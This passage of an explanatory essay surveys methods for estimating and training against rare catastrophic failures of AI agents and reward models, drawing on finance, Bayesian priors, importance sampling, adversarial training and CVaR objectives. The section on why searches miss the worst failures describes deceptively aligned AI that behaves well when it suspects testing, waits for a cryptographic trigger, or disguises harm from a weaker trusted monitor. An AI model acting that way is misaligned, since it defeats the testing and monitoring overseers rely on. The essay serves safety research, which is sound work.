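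Stock options therefore seem to imply milder disasters than the historical record, while currency options can imply worse ones. A single price cannot show which is right, because it depends on the probability of a disaster times the weight, M, that investors give to losses in it. If disasters were twice as likely as Burnside and colleagues assumed, the same prices would imply an M about half as large.

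Designers who want the best average outcome from an AI system need only the probability, so they would have to remove the weight M from any market price before using it to correct a reward model.

### Could anything play this part for AI?

An insurance premium is the nearest equivalent of an option price. Suppose an insurer charges 1.5 for each run that uses the shortcut, in return for covering the loss of 50,000. If the whole premium covers expected losses, it implies a 3-in-100,000 chance of losing the data, and the shortcut's expected value is −0.5. But if half the premium pays for the insurer's costs and its reward for taking on risk, the chance is 1.5 in 100,000 and the shortcut's expected value is +0.25. To choose between these estimates, a designer would need to know how the insurer set the premium.

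The insurer must also know something the developer does not. An insurer with claims from hundreds of companies probably does, but one that has seen only the same 2,000 clean runs can offer little more than a guess plus a margin. Premiums are least informative about the worst outcomes, because policies have upper limits and an insurer can't pay out more than it has.

Forecasters don't need a history of claims, but it is hard to tell which of them are good at judging rare risks, because their own records have a peso problem. Suppose one forecaster correctly puts the shortcut's risk at 1 in 10,000 and another puts it at 1 in 100,000. If 2,000 runs pass without a disaster, as they probably will, the second forecaster will get the better score.

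Experts can help more if designers ask them about the parts of a risk that leave records. Suppose backups fail silently on one server in 1,000, and one clean-up in ten deletes something that has no other copy. If these are independent, the shortcut destroys data once in 10,000 runs. Trial restorations on 3,000 servers would have a 95% chance of finding at least one silent failure, but it would take 30,000 runs of the shortcut to have the same chance of seeing data destroyed. If silent failures are more common on the servers with irreplaceable data, though, multiplying the two rates will understate the risk.

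### When nothing has happened, the prior decides

A developer with no outside evidence still has to start from some belief about the risk. In Bayesian statistics, this starting belief is called a prior, and the data then update it. A convenient prior for an unknown probability is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. Its average is a/(a + b), and after n runs without a disaster the average becomes

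a / (a + b + n)

After 2,000 clean runs, four developers with different priors would reach these conclusions about the shortcut:

| Prior | Average risk at the start | Average risk after 2,000 clean runs | Expected value of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,002 | −24 |
| Beta(1, 9,999) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 12,000 | −3.2 |
| Beta(1, 99,999) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 102,000 | +0.5 |
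| Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200,100 | +0.75 |

All four developers saw the same data, yet two should forbid the shortcut and two should allow it. The prior in the last row has an average risk 100 times as high as the one in the second row, but it leads to a much lower estimate after 2,000 clean runs. It puts most of its weight on probabilities very close to zero and a little on large ones, which the clean runs nearly rule out. A prior's average alone therefore doesn't show how cautious a developer should be after seeing the data.

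People often present Beta(1, 1), which treats every probability as equally likely, as the neutral choice. Under this prior, the shortcut becomes worthwhile only after about 50,000 clean runs, compared with about 500 under Beta(0.01, 0.99). The estimate of the risk under Beta(1, 1) stays about 100 times the other, however long the clean record gets. The two developers eventually agree on what to do only because both estimates approach zero and the loss is capped at 50,000.

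If losses have no upper limit, they may never agree. Weitzman (2007), in *Subjective Expectations and Asset-Return Puzzles*, examines the usual assumption that economic growth follows a normal distribution whose parameters investors know. Investors who must estimate those parameters should instead use the Student-t distribution, which has thicker tails. With a century of yearly data, it makes a fall of ten standard deviations several million times as likely as the normal distribution does. The probability is still minute, but as consumption falls towards zero, the value of an extra dollar rises faster than the Student-t probability shrinks, so the most extreme outcomes dominate the average. Weitzman finds that asset prices remain very sensitive to investors' priors even with unlimited data.

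An earlier draft, *A Unified Bayesian Theory of Equity "Puzzles"* (2005), uses a single number in the prior to control how thick the tail is. Changing that number can make the equity premium arbitrarily large, and one setting almost exactly reproduces the premium, the risk-free interest rate and the volatility of stocks. Bakshi and Skoulakis (2010), in *Do subjective expectations explain asset pricing puzzles?*, tested the idea with priors that they considered realistic and that kept every result finite. A designer can also keep the results finite by capping the loss from a catastrophe, but the size of the cap then partly determines which actions look worthwhile.

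### Turning a written warning into training data

Prior knowledge can also take the form of a sentence, such as "stay at least 0.3 metres from the hazard". Xue and colleagues, who study robots whose operators stop them before they crash, developed a method called PROCO that turns such sentences into training data. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads a description of the task and the safety rule, then writes a short program that labels any situation safe or unsafe. Its instructions tell it to be somewhat stricter than the rule.
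2. The researchers test the program on 100 examples of real violations, all of which it must catch. It should also label 10% to 30% of the safe data as unsafe, which ensures a margin of caution. If the program fails, the language model sees the results and tries again, up to ten times.
3. A set of neural networks learns from the safe data how each action changes the robot's situation.
4. Starting from situations in the data, PROCO uses these networks to simulate what the policy would do, with some random variation. It keeps the simulated moves that the program labels unsafe.
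5. PROCO learns from these moves which situations are safe now but doomed, because every available action leads to a violation sooner or later.
6. The policy learns to seek reward where it can remain safe and to minimise violations where it can't.

In one task, a robot had to push a box without coming within 0.3 metres of a hazard or touching a pillar. The language model's first program labelled only 2% of the safe data as unsafe, and its second labelled 40%. Its third program set the limits at 0.45 metres from a hazard and 0.6 metres from a pillar.

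To find doomed situations, let h(s) be positive if situation s is unsafe and negative if it is safe. Leaving out a discount for distant events, PROCO estimates

V(s) = max{h(s), min over actions of V(next situation)}

V(s) is positive if the robot is already in violation or if even its best action leads to a violation. A robot that can no longer stop before it reaches a wall has a positive V although it hasn't hit anything. When the networks' predictions of what happens next differ, PROCO uses the worst one. The margin of caution also shortens the path from a situation where a violation is unavoidable to one that the program labels unsafe, so errors in the simulation have less time to build up. In the main experiments, each simulation lasted a single step.

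Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 simulated robot tasks after removing every violation from the training data. They added it to three existing methods, and it worked best with one called FISOR. In the results below, a cost of 1 or less counts as safe, and rewards are scaled so that 0 is the lowest in the dataset and 1 is the highest.

| Task | Cost, FISOR alone | Cost with PROCO | Reward, FISOR alone | Reward with PROCO |
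|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car pressing buttons (easier version) | 28.01 | 0.60 | 0.47 | −0.03 |
| Point robot pressing buttons (harder version) | 14.69 | 2.76 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Point robot reaching a goal (easier version) | 5.70 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| Two-legged cheetah running | 16.13 | 0.00 | 1.03 | 0.48 |
| Four-legged ant running | 10.47 | 0.00 | 1.01 | 0.52 |
| Average of all 17 tasks | 10.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

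Adding PROCO to FISOR raised the number of safe tasks from 0 to 15, but lost most of the reward. The cheetah and the ant kept about half of theirs. The car in the first row earned slightly less than the worst run in the dataset, so it was safe partly because it achieved nothing. Adding PROCO to the other two methods raised the number of safe tasks from 2 to 8 and from 1 to 12.

The 100 real violations were helpful but not essential. With the language model's first program and no feedback, the average cost was 1.45 and 8 of the 17 tasks were safe. Most of the fall in cost therefore came from the written rule and the simulation, neither of which needs an example of the disaster. This is the most direct evidence so far that outside knowledge can make up for missing examples of failure, though these robots learned from rewards that the researchers had defined, not from a reward model trained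 on human comparisons.

### What the written warning has to contain

PROCO depends above all on someone stating what is dangerous. In these experiments, the language model turned a stated rule into code and did not have to work out that hazards were dangerous.

The danger must also be visible in the data the program reads. One task set a speed limit for a walking robot, but the data recorded only the robot's speed at the end of each step, and the robot could exceed the limit in between. A program that applied the rule with a 5% margin still missed 2 of the 100 violations, and the language model had to widen the margin twice more. Nobody would have noticed the missed violations without real ones to test the program against.

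A designer might give the maintenance agent the rule "Never delete a database that has no backup." A program could enforce this by checking the log for a successful backup report. But if the backup system reports success without saving anything, the program would approve the deletion. Simulation would not help, because networks trained on safe runs would have learned that a reported backup is a real one. The rule would have to require a successful trial restoration, and a designer would probably think of that only if they already suspected that the reports could be false.

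PROCO also treats every violation alike and aims for none. That suits a rule nobody should ever break, but it does not help a designer decide whether a shortcut is worth a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing data, because the program's labels include neither the probability nor the size of the loss.

### Which imagined disasters to take seriously

Designers, like economists, can invent an unseen disaster to justify almost anything. Someone defending the shortcut could suppose that checking a backup corrupts the database once in 10,000 checks. The careful procedure would then be worth −5 per run, and the shortcut, at −4, would be the better choice. Imagined disasters can improve a reward model only if designers have grounds for choosing among them.

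One requirement is that the disaster must affect the options differently. Crooked Timber's *Marty Weitzman on the equity premium* (2004) points out that economists who tried to explain the premium with catastrophes had trouble describing one that would ruin stocks but leave bonds safe. Hyperinflation, revolution and nuclear war did not fit that description. Similarly, a fire in the data centre would destroy the database however the agent had cleaned the disk, so the possibility of one gives no reason to prefer one cleaning procedure to the other.

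The disaster also needs a mechanism that someone can examine. An engineer can read the code for the backup check and see whether it writes to the database. If it only reads, the imagined corruption becomes much less plausible. The shortcut would still look dangerous after such an examination, because backups do fail and deleted files disappear.

Designers don't need to know the exact risk if the evidence puts it well above or well below the shortcut's break-even rate of 1 in 50,000. Like economists, they should settle on their estimate before they work out what it would justify.

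In PROCO, the researchers limit imagined dangers by asking for a program that labels at most 30% of the safe data as unsafe. This keeps a vague warning from ruling out nearly everything the robot has done. But they chose the 30% figure themselves, and a higher one might be right for data with many narrow escapes.

Burnside and colleagues acknowledge that they could always find some disaster to fit the profits of the carry trade. To test theirs, they estimated M again from the stock market. Hedging against falls in stock prices turned an average gain of 6.9% a year into a loss of 4.8%, which implied that stocks would fall by 19% in the missing disaster and that M was 82. This is close to the 106 estimated from currencies, which would be a coincidence if the disaster were invented. However, the test is weak, because the currency estimate had a standard error of 38, so anything from about 30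 to 180 would have been consistent with it.

Designers could make the same kind of comparison by estimating the shortcut's risk from other companies' incident records, from insurance premiums and from the failure rates of backup systems. If all three estimates were about 1 in 10,000, the designers would have good reason to build that risk into the reward model, but they would first need to check that the insurer had not taken its figure from the same incident records.

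## Can the missing failures be produced on purpose?

Developers who suspect that backups sometimes fail can test the maintenance agent before a customer loses data. They can set up servers whose backup systems save nothing, give the agent a clean-up job on each one, and watch what it does. Failures are common in a test like this, which makes them easy to study. But the test doesn't show how often they happen in real use, and whether the agent should take the shortcut depends on that frequency.

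### Sampling where disasters are common

Importance sampling recovers the original frequency by weighting each test result. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in real use and q(x) its probability in the test, and let C(x) be 1 if the run ends in disaster and 0 if it doesn't. After n test runs, the estimated probability of disaster is

(1/n) Σ [p(x)/q(x)] C(x)

Suppose one server in 10,000 has a broken backup system, and the shortcut destroys data only on those servers. Developers break the backups on one in ten of 2,000 test servers, then run the shortcut on all 2,000. About 200 runs destroy data. Broken backups are 1,000 times as common in the test as in real use, so each of these runs counts as 0.0001/0.1, or a thousandth of a disaster. The estimated disaster rate is 200 × 0.001 / 2,000, which is the correct 1 in 10,000.

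With 2,000 ordinary runs, the standard error of the estimate would be about 220% of the true probability, compared with about 7% in the enriched test. Ordinary testing would take about 2.2 million runs to be as precise.

The estimate is also unbiased, meaning that if developers repeated the test many times, the average result would equal the true probability. This requires that every disaster that can happen in real use can also happen in the test. If q(x) is zero for some disaster, the estimate leaves it out, however many runs the developers add.

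This method has its own peso problem when a possible disaster remains rare in the test. Suppose broken backups cause only half of the losses, and the other half happen on ordinary servers when the agent follows a wrong file path. If the test makes only broken backups more common, there is a 91% chance that 2,000 runs include no wrong-path loss. The estimate is then about half the true risk. If a wrong-path loss occurs, it counts as 1.1 disasters and raises the estimate to about six times the true risk. The estimate is correct on average, but most developers who run the test once will get the low figure, with a small standard error that makes it look reliable.

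Importance sampling also requires p(x), the real frequency of each situation. Developers can calculate p(x) exactly for a language model's answers, because the model computes the probability of every word it writes. But they have to survey real servers to find out how common broken backups are, because the test only shows how the agent behaves when a backup is broken.

### Harmful answers from models that usually refuse

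Angell and colleagues estimate how likely a language model is to give a harmful answer by altering the model so that it refuses less often. They sample answers from the altered version and weight each one by how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the altered one. Blending some of the original model into the altered one ensures that it can produce any answer the original could. The alteration must not be too strong, because a heavily altered model mostly writes things the original almost never would.

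The estimates generally agreed with those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. With ordinary sampling, there would be a 95% chance that none of the 500 answers was harmful.

To show why such small probabilities matter, they asked five models 313 harmful questions, without trying to get around the models' safety training. They first took one answer to each question, built from the most likely word at every step, and then 10,000 answers with the usual randomness.

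| Model | Questions with a harmful answer, one try | Questions with a harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An AI judge decided which answers were harmful, and it could make a mistake on any of the 10,000 answers to each question. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to give at least one harmful answer to 63% of the questions. The judge must have been more accurate than that on Olmo's answers, but its errors could still account for some of the increase. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes, and that a capable misaligned model might cause harm that a judge would not recognise.

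### Failures too rare to find

Importance sampling still has to find some examples of the failure. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested it on extremely rare outputs. Wu and Hilton fed random text to tiny language models with one, two or four layers and estimated how often each model would choose a particular token next. The true frequencies ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. They used 4.3 billion inputs to measure these frequencies, but let each estimation method run the model only about 65,000 times.

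Two versions of importance sampling, which favoured inputs likely to produce the token, gave the best estimates. Wu and Hilton also tried to estimate the frequencies without finding any examples. One method recorded the model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) for ordinary inputs, split each record into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,000 real records into 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which produced the rare token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, just as a designer who multiplies the rate of backup failures by the rate of irreplaceable files assumes that those are independent. It did worse than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling.

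Wu and Hilton argue that such methods are still worth developing, because searching for examples is sometimes hopeless. They imagine a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a kind of scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a chosen code would be practically impossible, but the probability of any one code is easy to calculate because the codes behave like random numbers.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same test and found that importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest tokens as exactly zero, because none of the inputs it sampled produced them. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not know.

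Parulekar and Liu's own method divides a rare event into a series of more common steps, just as a one-in-a-million event could be estimated from six successive one-in-ten events. It searches among internal activations instead of inputs. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, it gave the best results for the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied for best on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, Wu and Hilton's recombination method did better, because its estimates tend to be too high. Overestimating is an advantage when the event is a catastrophe, although a large overestimate could rule out a useful shortcut. Both studies concern single tokens from very small models, so they are weak evidence about whether anyone could estimate the risk that an agent will destroy a database.

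### What happens if a reward model learns from enriched data

Developers who have produced failures will want to train on them, but this changes how often failures appear in the data, which can distort what a model learns. Political scientists who study wars have a similar problem. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, describe a dataset with one entry for each pair of countries in each year since the Second World War. Only 1,042 of its 303,814 entries, or 0.34%, are wars. They recommend collecting details on all the wars and a small random sample of the other entries, which can save up to 99% of the variable cost of data collection.

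Logistic regression, the standard method for predicting yes-or-no events, can still learn from such a sample which factors make war more likely and by how much. Only its intercept, which sets the overall level of risk, is wrong. To correct it, King and Zeng subtract

ln{[(1 − τ)/τ] × [ȳ/(1 − ȳ)]}

where τ is the true fraction of events and ȳ is their fraction in the sample. If half of the sample consists of wars, the correction is ln 291, or 5.67. It changes a predicted probability of 50% to 0.34%, and one of 90% to 3%. Another solution is to weight each event by τ/ȳ and each non-event by (1 − τ)/(1 − ȳ), the same weights that importance sampling would use.

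Suppose developers train a separate model to predict whether a run will destroy data, and 10% of the shortcut runs in its training set destroyed data. The correction is ln 1,111, or about 7, which lowers the predicted risk from 10% to 1 in 10,000. Without it, the estimated average loss from the shortcut would be 5,000 per run instead of 5.

A reward model fitted to comparisons has no meaningful intercept to correct, because adding a constant to every score leaves the comparisons unchanged. Extra disasters in the training data do no harm if the model's input includes how each run ended. The model can then score lucky runs separately from runs that destroyed a database, and more examples of destroyed databases give it more chances to learn that they are bad.

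The frequencies matter if the reward model has to score the shortcut when the agent takes it, before the outcome is known. Suppose labellers compare each shortcut run with a careful one and judge only by the outcomes. The table shows the score the shortcut would get relative to the careful procedure, and the score it would get if labellers instead gave each outcome its true reward as a number and the reward model learned the average.

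| Shortcut runs that destroy data | Score from comparisons | Score from prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000, the true rate | +9.2 | −4 |
| 10%, without correction | +2.2 | −4,999 |
| 50%, without correction | 0 | −25,000 |
| 10% or 50%, weighted back to the true rate | +9.2 | −4 |

When a reward model is trained on comparisons, adding disasters to the data lowers the shortcut's score by an amount that depends on how many disasters the developers add. Weighting those disasters by how often they really happen brings back the original mistake, because the comparisons don't record how bad a disaster is. The same correction gives the right answer if the labels put a number on how bad each outcome is.

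The correction also depends on knowing τ. Historians have counted the wars, but a developer who has never seen a disaster outside a test would have to estimate τ from evidence such as other companies' records. An estimate ten times too low would make the shortcut look worthwhile again.

King and Zeng also warn against drawing events and non-events from different places. If researchers compare liver cancer patients from a local hospital with healthy people from the whole country, they may mistake the habits of people who see doctors for causes of cancer. Similarly, if every destroyed database comes from a test server and every successful run from a customer's server, a reward model could learn to give low scores to runs on test servers rather than runs without backups. Developers can reduce this risk by including successful runs from the same test servers.

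Even with the right frequencies, logistic regression tends to underestimate rare risks when it has few events to learn from. By King and Zeng's rough formula for a simple case, estimates from 30,000 runs with an average risk of 1 in 10,000 would be about 15% too low. They provide a correction for this too.

### Learning where an agent will fail

Importance sampling works best when developers know which situations are dangerous. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied simulated agents that drove a car or kept a human-like body standing. Agents fail often early in training, so the researchers used those failures to train a network to predict which starting conditions were dangerous. They then tested the finished agent on the conditions with the highest predicted risk.

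| Median number of runs needed to find one failure | Random testing | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Standing | 110,000 | 33 |

The standing agents had trained for 300,000 runs, so even a random test of that length would have had a noticeable chance of finding no failures. Random testing took an average of 77 hours to find one failure, while the guided search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes beforehand to train the predictor.

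They also used the predictor for importance sampling. To minimise the error, they weighted each condition's natural frequency by the square root of its predicted risk, so they tested a condition with 100 times the predicted risk of another ten times as often, relative to its natural frequency. To get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, they needed 750 runs instead of 11,000 for driving, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for standing.

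Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this approach would not be enough if the finished agent failed in completely different ways from its earlier versions. They also tried repeating every starting condition that had caused a failure in training. One agent trained to stand had learned to handle those particular conditions, so the test found no failures, but the agent still fell from other positions.

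An early version of the maintenance agent might delete files more recklessly, which would help developers find the jobs where deletion is risky. But a reckless agent wouldn't make broken backups more common. If none of the test servers had a broken backup, the predictor would have no failures of that kind to learn from.

### Training against the failures

In adversarial training, people or programs search for inputs that make a model fail, and developers add those inputs to its training data. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried this on a harmless substitute for a catastrophe in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*. One language model continued stories, and a second, the classifier, had to block any continuation in which a character got hurt.

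Researchers attacked the classifier in three rounds and trained it on the results each time. Contractors first wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier missed. A language model then paraphrased these passages to produce thousands more. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements.

Before this training, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find a missed injury with the tool and 20 minutes without it. Afterwards they took 26 minutes with it and 44 without. The remaining failures also tended to be less blatant. In a sample of the original classifier's failures, one of the worst implied that a character had lost their only hand. One of the worst from the final classifier implied that a character's father was already dead.

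Doubling the time is progress, but someone willing to spend half an hour can still defeat the classifier. A better attacker could also do more than the contractors' times suggest, since the researchers found more blatant failures in their own attempts. On ordinary stories, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after the training, which is too few misses to tell whether the training made the classifier more reliable.

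Much of that reliability came from a strict threshold. The classifier blocked about a quarter of harmless continuations, which hardly affected the stories' quality because the other model could write another sentence. A maintenance agent whose action is blocked may not have another way to free the disk space.

### Correcting the agent or the reward model

A failure found by testing an agent may or may not be the reward model's fault. If the agent destroys a database in a test, developers can check the score the reward model gives that run. If the score is very low, the reward model is right about the outcome, and the agent may need more practice in similar situations. If the score is high, further training with that reward model would encourage the agent to destroy databases again. Training the agent to avoid the failure would not correct the reward model's score.

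Ziegler and colleagues corrected the classifier that judged the stories but did not change the model that wrote them. *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) applies a similar idea to reward models. Its method, REFORM, uses a reward model's own scores to find that model's mistakes.

One method finds good answers with low scores by using a language model trained to write answers that people prefer. At each step, it considers only that model's most likely next words and chooses among them mainly by how much they lower the reward model's score, but also by how likely they are, to keep the text fluent. To find bad answers with high scores, it uses another language model, trained on reversed preferences, and chooses words that raise the score. It keeps a new answer only if the reward model ranks it wrongly against the other answer in the original pair, then retrains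 the reward model with these examples included.

The researchers tested REFORM on two public datasets with 42,537 and 75,077 comparisons, and created new answers for only 5% of each. The retrained reward models were generally more robust to padding, repetition and misspelled harmful words, though slightly less robust to capital letters. Their accuracy on ordinary comparisons fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other. With 512 test pairs from each dataset, differences this small could be due to chance. Policies trained with the new reward models were about as fluent as before, and an AI judge rated their answers slightly less harmful.

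REFORM can correct a reward model whose scores conflict with the preferences in its training data, but it can't correct the preferences themselves. If labellers saw a shortcut only when it happened to work, and preferred it, a language model trained on their choices would take the shortcut too. REFORM would then treat a low score for the shortcut as a mistake and train the reward model to raise it. This could remove a useful bias against the shortcut that the reward model had kept from pretraining.

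Pathmanathan and Huang used automatic labels to save money, but note that people could check the new examples instead. They say that searching through text may never find every mistake, and suggest that strong guarantees would require working with the reward model's internal representations.

### Asking people to judge imagined runs

People can also judge behaviour that no agent has carried out. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) proposes ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"), a method that composes trajectories for people to evaluate.

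For the maintenance agent, developers could write an imagined run in which the backup system reports success, the agent deletes the database, and a restoration then fails. Labellers could compare this run with a careful one, which would give the reward model an example of a catastrophe without anyone losing data. Developers could also look for imagined runs with unusually high scores, since training would push the agent towards these. If the reward model gave a high score to deleting a live database because this freed space, labellers could correct the score before any agent tried it.

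This wouldn't reveal the shortcut's danger as easily, because a lucky shortcut scores only slightly higher than a careful run. Developers would have to show labellers the same shortcut on two servers, one with a working backup and one without, and tell them how common each kind of server is.

Like PROCO's simulated violations, imagined runs can include only dangers the simulator can represent. But they can be more specific than PROCO's written rules, because labellers see what the agent did and what happened next, which could help them judge how large the loss is.

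### Why a search can miss the worst failures

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives several reasons why adversarial training may not prevent catastrophes. Users may try inputs that the testers never considered, or search harder for failures than the testers did. An intelligent AI system might also be "deceptively aligned", meaning that it behaves well on purpose when it suspects it is being trained, then causes harm later.

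Some of these gaps may be smaller than they look. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, training on earlier attacks also made the classifier more resistant to later attacks of a different kind. Developers can inspect a model's internal workings, which most users can't, so they can sometimes search for failures more efficiently. But both points depend on the model behaving the same way in testing as in use. More testing would be much less informative about a system that could recognise a test. A system that couldn't recognise one might still pass if its harmful behaviour was too rare to appear in the sample.

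The Alignment Research Center proposes estimating the probability of harm without finding an example of it. Suppose a harmful action requires 20 features to be present in the model's internal activations at once, and each appears in 1% of runs. If the features are independent, the probability of harm is 1 in 10^40. A much higher estimate could be a warning, even if nobody had found an input that caused harm. The estimate wouldn't have to be precise, because a harmless system is very unlikely to carry out a complicated harmful plan by chance, while a deceptive one should occasionally mistake a test for real use.

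The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that its proposal is far from working, and its methods had not beaten importance sampling when it published the proposal. Parulekar and Liu's results are more encouraging, but only for very small models. Treating related features as independent can lead to large errors. In one of the Alignment Research Center's examples, a network always produces the same output, but a method that models one layer at a time would estimate the probability of that output at one half.

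The method also needs a way to recognise harm. The Alignment Research Center suggests using a weaker, trusted AI system for this, but that system might overlook harm that a stronger one had disguised. A deceptive system could also wait until it sees something that testers can't produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve.

The maintenance agent can destroy a database without deceiving anyone if it relies on a false backup report. Even a perfect analysis of its activations would show only how it responds to the report, not whether the report is true.

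## Do tail-risk objectives help when no catastrophe was observed?

Developers can also train a policy with a tail-risk objective, which maximises its score in the worst cases instead of its average score, as ordinary training does. This can make the policy safer when bad outcomes appear in the data. But if the data contains no catastrophe, the worst cases in it are only slow or clumsy runs, and a policy that avoids those can still be dangerous.

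### The average of the worst cases

The usual measure of tail risk is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome in the worst fraction α of cases. To estimate the 1% CVaR from 10,000 runs, developers average the 100 lowest rewards.

Among 10,000 runs of the maintenance agent's shortcut, we expect one to destroy data and earn −50,000, and the rest to earn 1 each. The lowest 100 are then the one disaster and 99 harmless runs, so the CVaR is about −499. The careful procedure always earns 0, so its CVaR is 0.

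Sorting is awkward during training because the boundary of the worst 1% moves whenever the policy changes. R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev found an equivalent form that is easier to optimise:

CVaR_α(Z) = max over η of { η − (1/α) E[max(η − Z, 0)] }

Here Z is the reward and η is a trial value for the boundary. The formula takes η and subtracts the average shortfall below it, multiplied by 1/α. For the shortcut, the best η is 1 and a disaster falls short by 50,001, so the formula gives 1 − 100 × 0.0001 × 50,001, or about −499 again. A training algorithm can adjust η and the policy together.

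But a sample of 2,000 shortcut runs will probably contain no disaster. In that case every outcome is +1, and so is the CVaR at any α. If the sample contains one disaster, the worst 1% is 20 runs that average about −2,499, which is five times as bad as the true CVaR.

The shortcut's true average of −4 is already enough reason to reject it. CVaR gives extra weight to rare losses, but the designers here don't know about the loss. The extra weight can also rule out a good choice. If the shortcut destroyed data once in 100,000 runs, it would earn 0.5 on average, but its 1% CVaR would be about −49. Refusing it would make sense only for a company that could not survive a single loss.

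### Why reweighting cannot add an outcome

CVaR is also the lowest average that someone could get by reweighting the outcomes, if no outcome may count for more than 1/α times its probability:

CVaR_α(Z) = min over w of E[wZ], where 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/α and E[w] = 1

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula of this kind for a wider family of risk measures. With α at 1%, a disaster can get up to 100 times the weight of its share of the sample, but a disaster that is absent from the sample still gets zero weight.

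A tail-risk objective can even make a hidden danger more attractive. Suppose one careful run in 50 takes so long that it scores −3, the other careful runs average 0, and every shortcut in the data scores 1. The shortcut leads by 1.06 on average, but by 4 on the 1% CVaR. The data contain small failures of the careful procedure but none of the shortcut, so focusing on the worst outcomes favors the shortcut even more. Lo's hypothetical hedge fund got its high Sharpe ratio in much the same way.

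### What the objectives achieve when failures are common

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha et al., 2025) brought CVaR into training from human feedback. In each round, a language model completes a batch of texts and a reward model scores them. The algorithm learns from the whole batch at first, because a policy also needs examples of success, then gradually drops the highest-scoring texts until only the worst fraction remains.

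They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue film reviews in a positive tone and online comments without toxicity. On the most negative or toxic openings, it scored better than models trained with ordinary RLHF and five other baselines. Its text quality score got slightly worse.

A model trained this way has a fixed α, so a developer who wants several levels of caution must train several models. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained one model that takes α as an input. They used Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, with a second network to predict η. They trained the model on five values of α from 10% to 90%, and at values in between it did nearly as well as models trained specifically for those values. On a test of harmful requests, the worst 20% of its answers had an average safety score of 8.54, compared with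 8.58 for the specifically trained model.

Horwitz and colleagues trained a policy using a preference model instead of a single reward score. The policy plays against a copy of itself and tries to write the answer that the preference model favours. It maximises its average chance of winning, with extra weight on the opponent's answers it does badly against. The training data came from a public dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. In testing, an answer won only if an AI judge preferred it and a cost model rated it safer than the opponent's.

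| Result (higher is better) | Ordinary or nearly ordinary objective | Tail-risk objective |
|---|---|---|
| Chaudhary and colleagues: sentiment after the most negative review openings | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Chaudhary and colleagues: lack of toxicity after the most toxic comment openings | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Liu and colleagues: safety in the worst 20% of answers | 5.57 | 8.54 |
| Horwitz and colleagues: win rate on the worst 12.5% of random prompts | 27.1% | 37.1% |

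The size of some of these gains is uncertain. Chaudhary and colleagues' sentiment scores had standard deviations of about 0.4 and 0.5 across three training runs. Horwitz and colleagues' figures come from 100 prompts, so the worst 12.5% is only about a dozen. Their best result used entropic risk, which gives exponentially more weight to worse outcomes. CVaR with α at 25% did almost as well, with a win rate of 36.8%, but lowering α to 12.5% reduced the win rate to 30.8%. The smaller α did worse even on the worst 12.5% of prompts, perhaps because it left fewer examples to learn from.

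None of these tails is nearly as rare as the catastrophes at issue here. The smallest tail Liu and colleagues trained on was 10%, and a disaster that happens once in 10,000 runs is a thousand times rarer.

Tail-risk objectives also rely on a learned score to identify the worst outcomes, and that score can be wrong. In one example from Chaudhary and colleagues, a review opens by calling a film awful and its plot stupid. The risk-averse model continued by calling the acting fantastic, and the score rose from −2.99 to +0.69. The classifier scored the cheerful words positively even though the review no longer made sense.

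Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reward and cost models are imperfect substitutes for human judgement. They also had a separate AI judge compare the answers, and its comparisons supported the main results. This makes it less likely that the policy had merely exploited the cost model. But if a reward model gives a run that destroys a database the same score as one that avoids doing so by luck, the destructive run won't be among the worst 1%, even if it happens during training.

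### Extending the tail beyond the largest loss

Extreme value theory offers a way to train against losses somewhat larger than any in the sample. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the losses above a threshold u, then calculate CVaR from the fitted curve:

average loss in the worst fraction α ≈ u + [σ/(1 − ξ)] × [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ]

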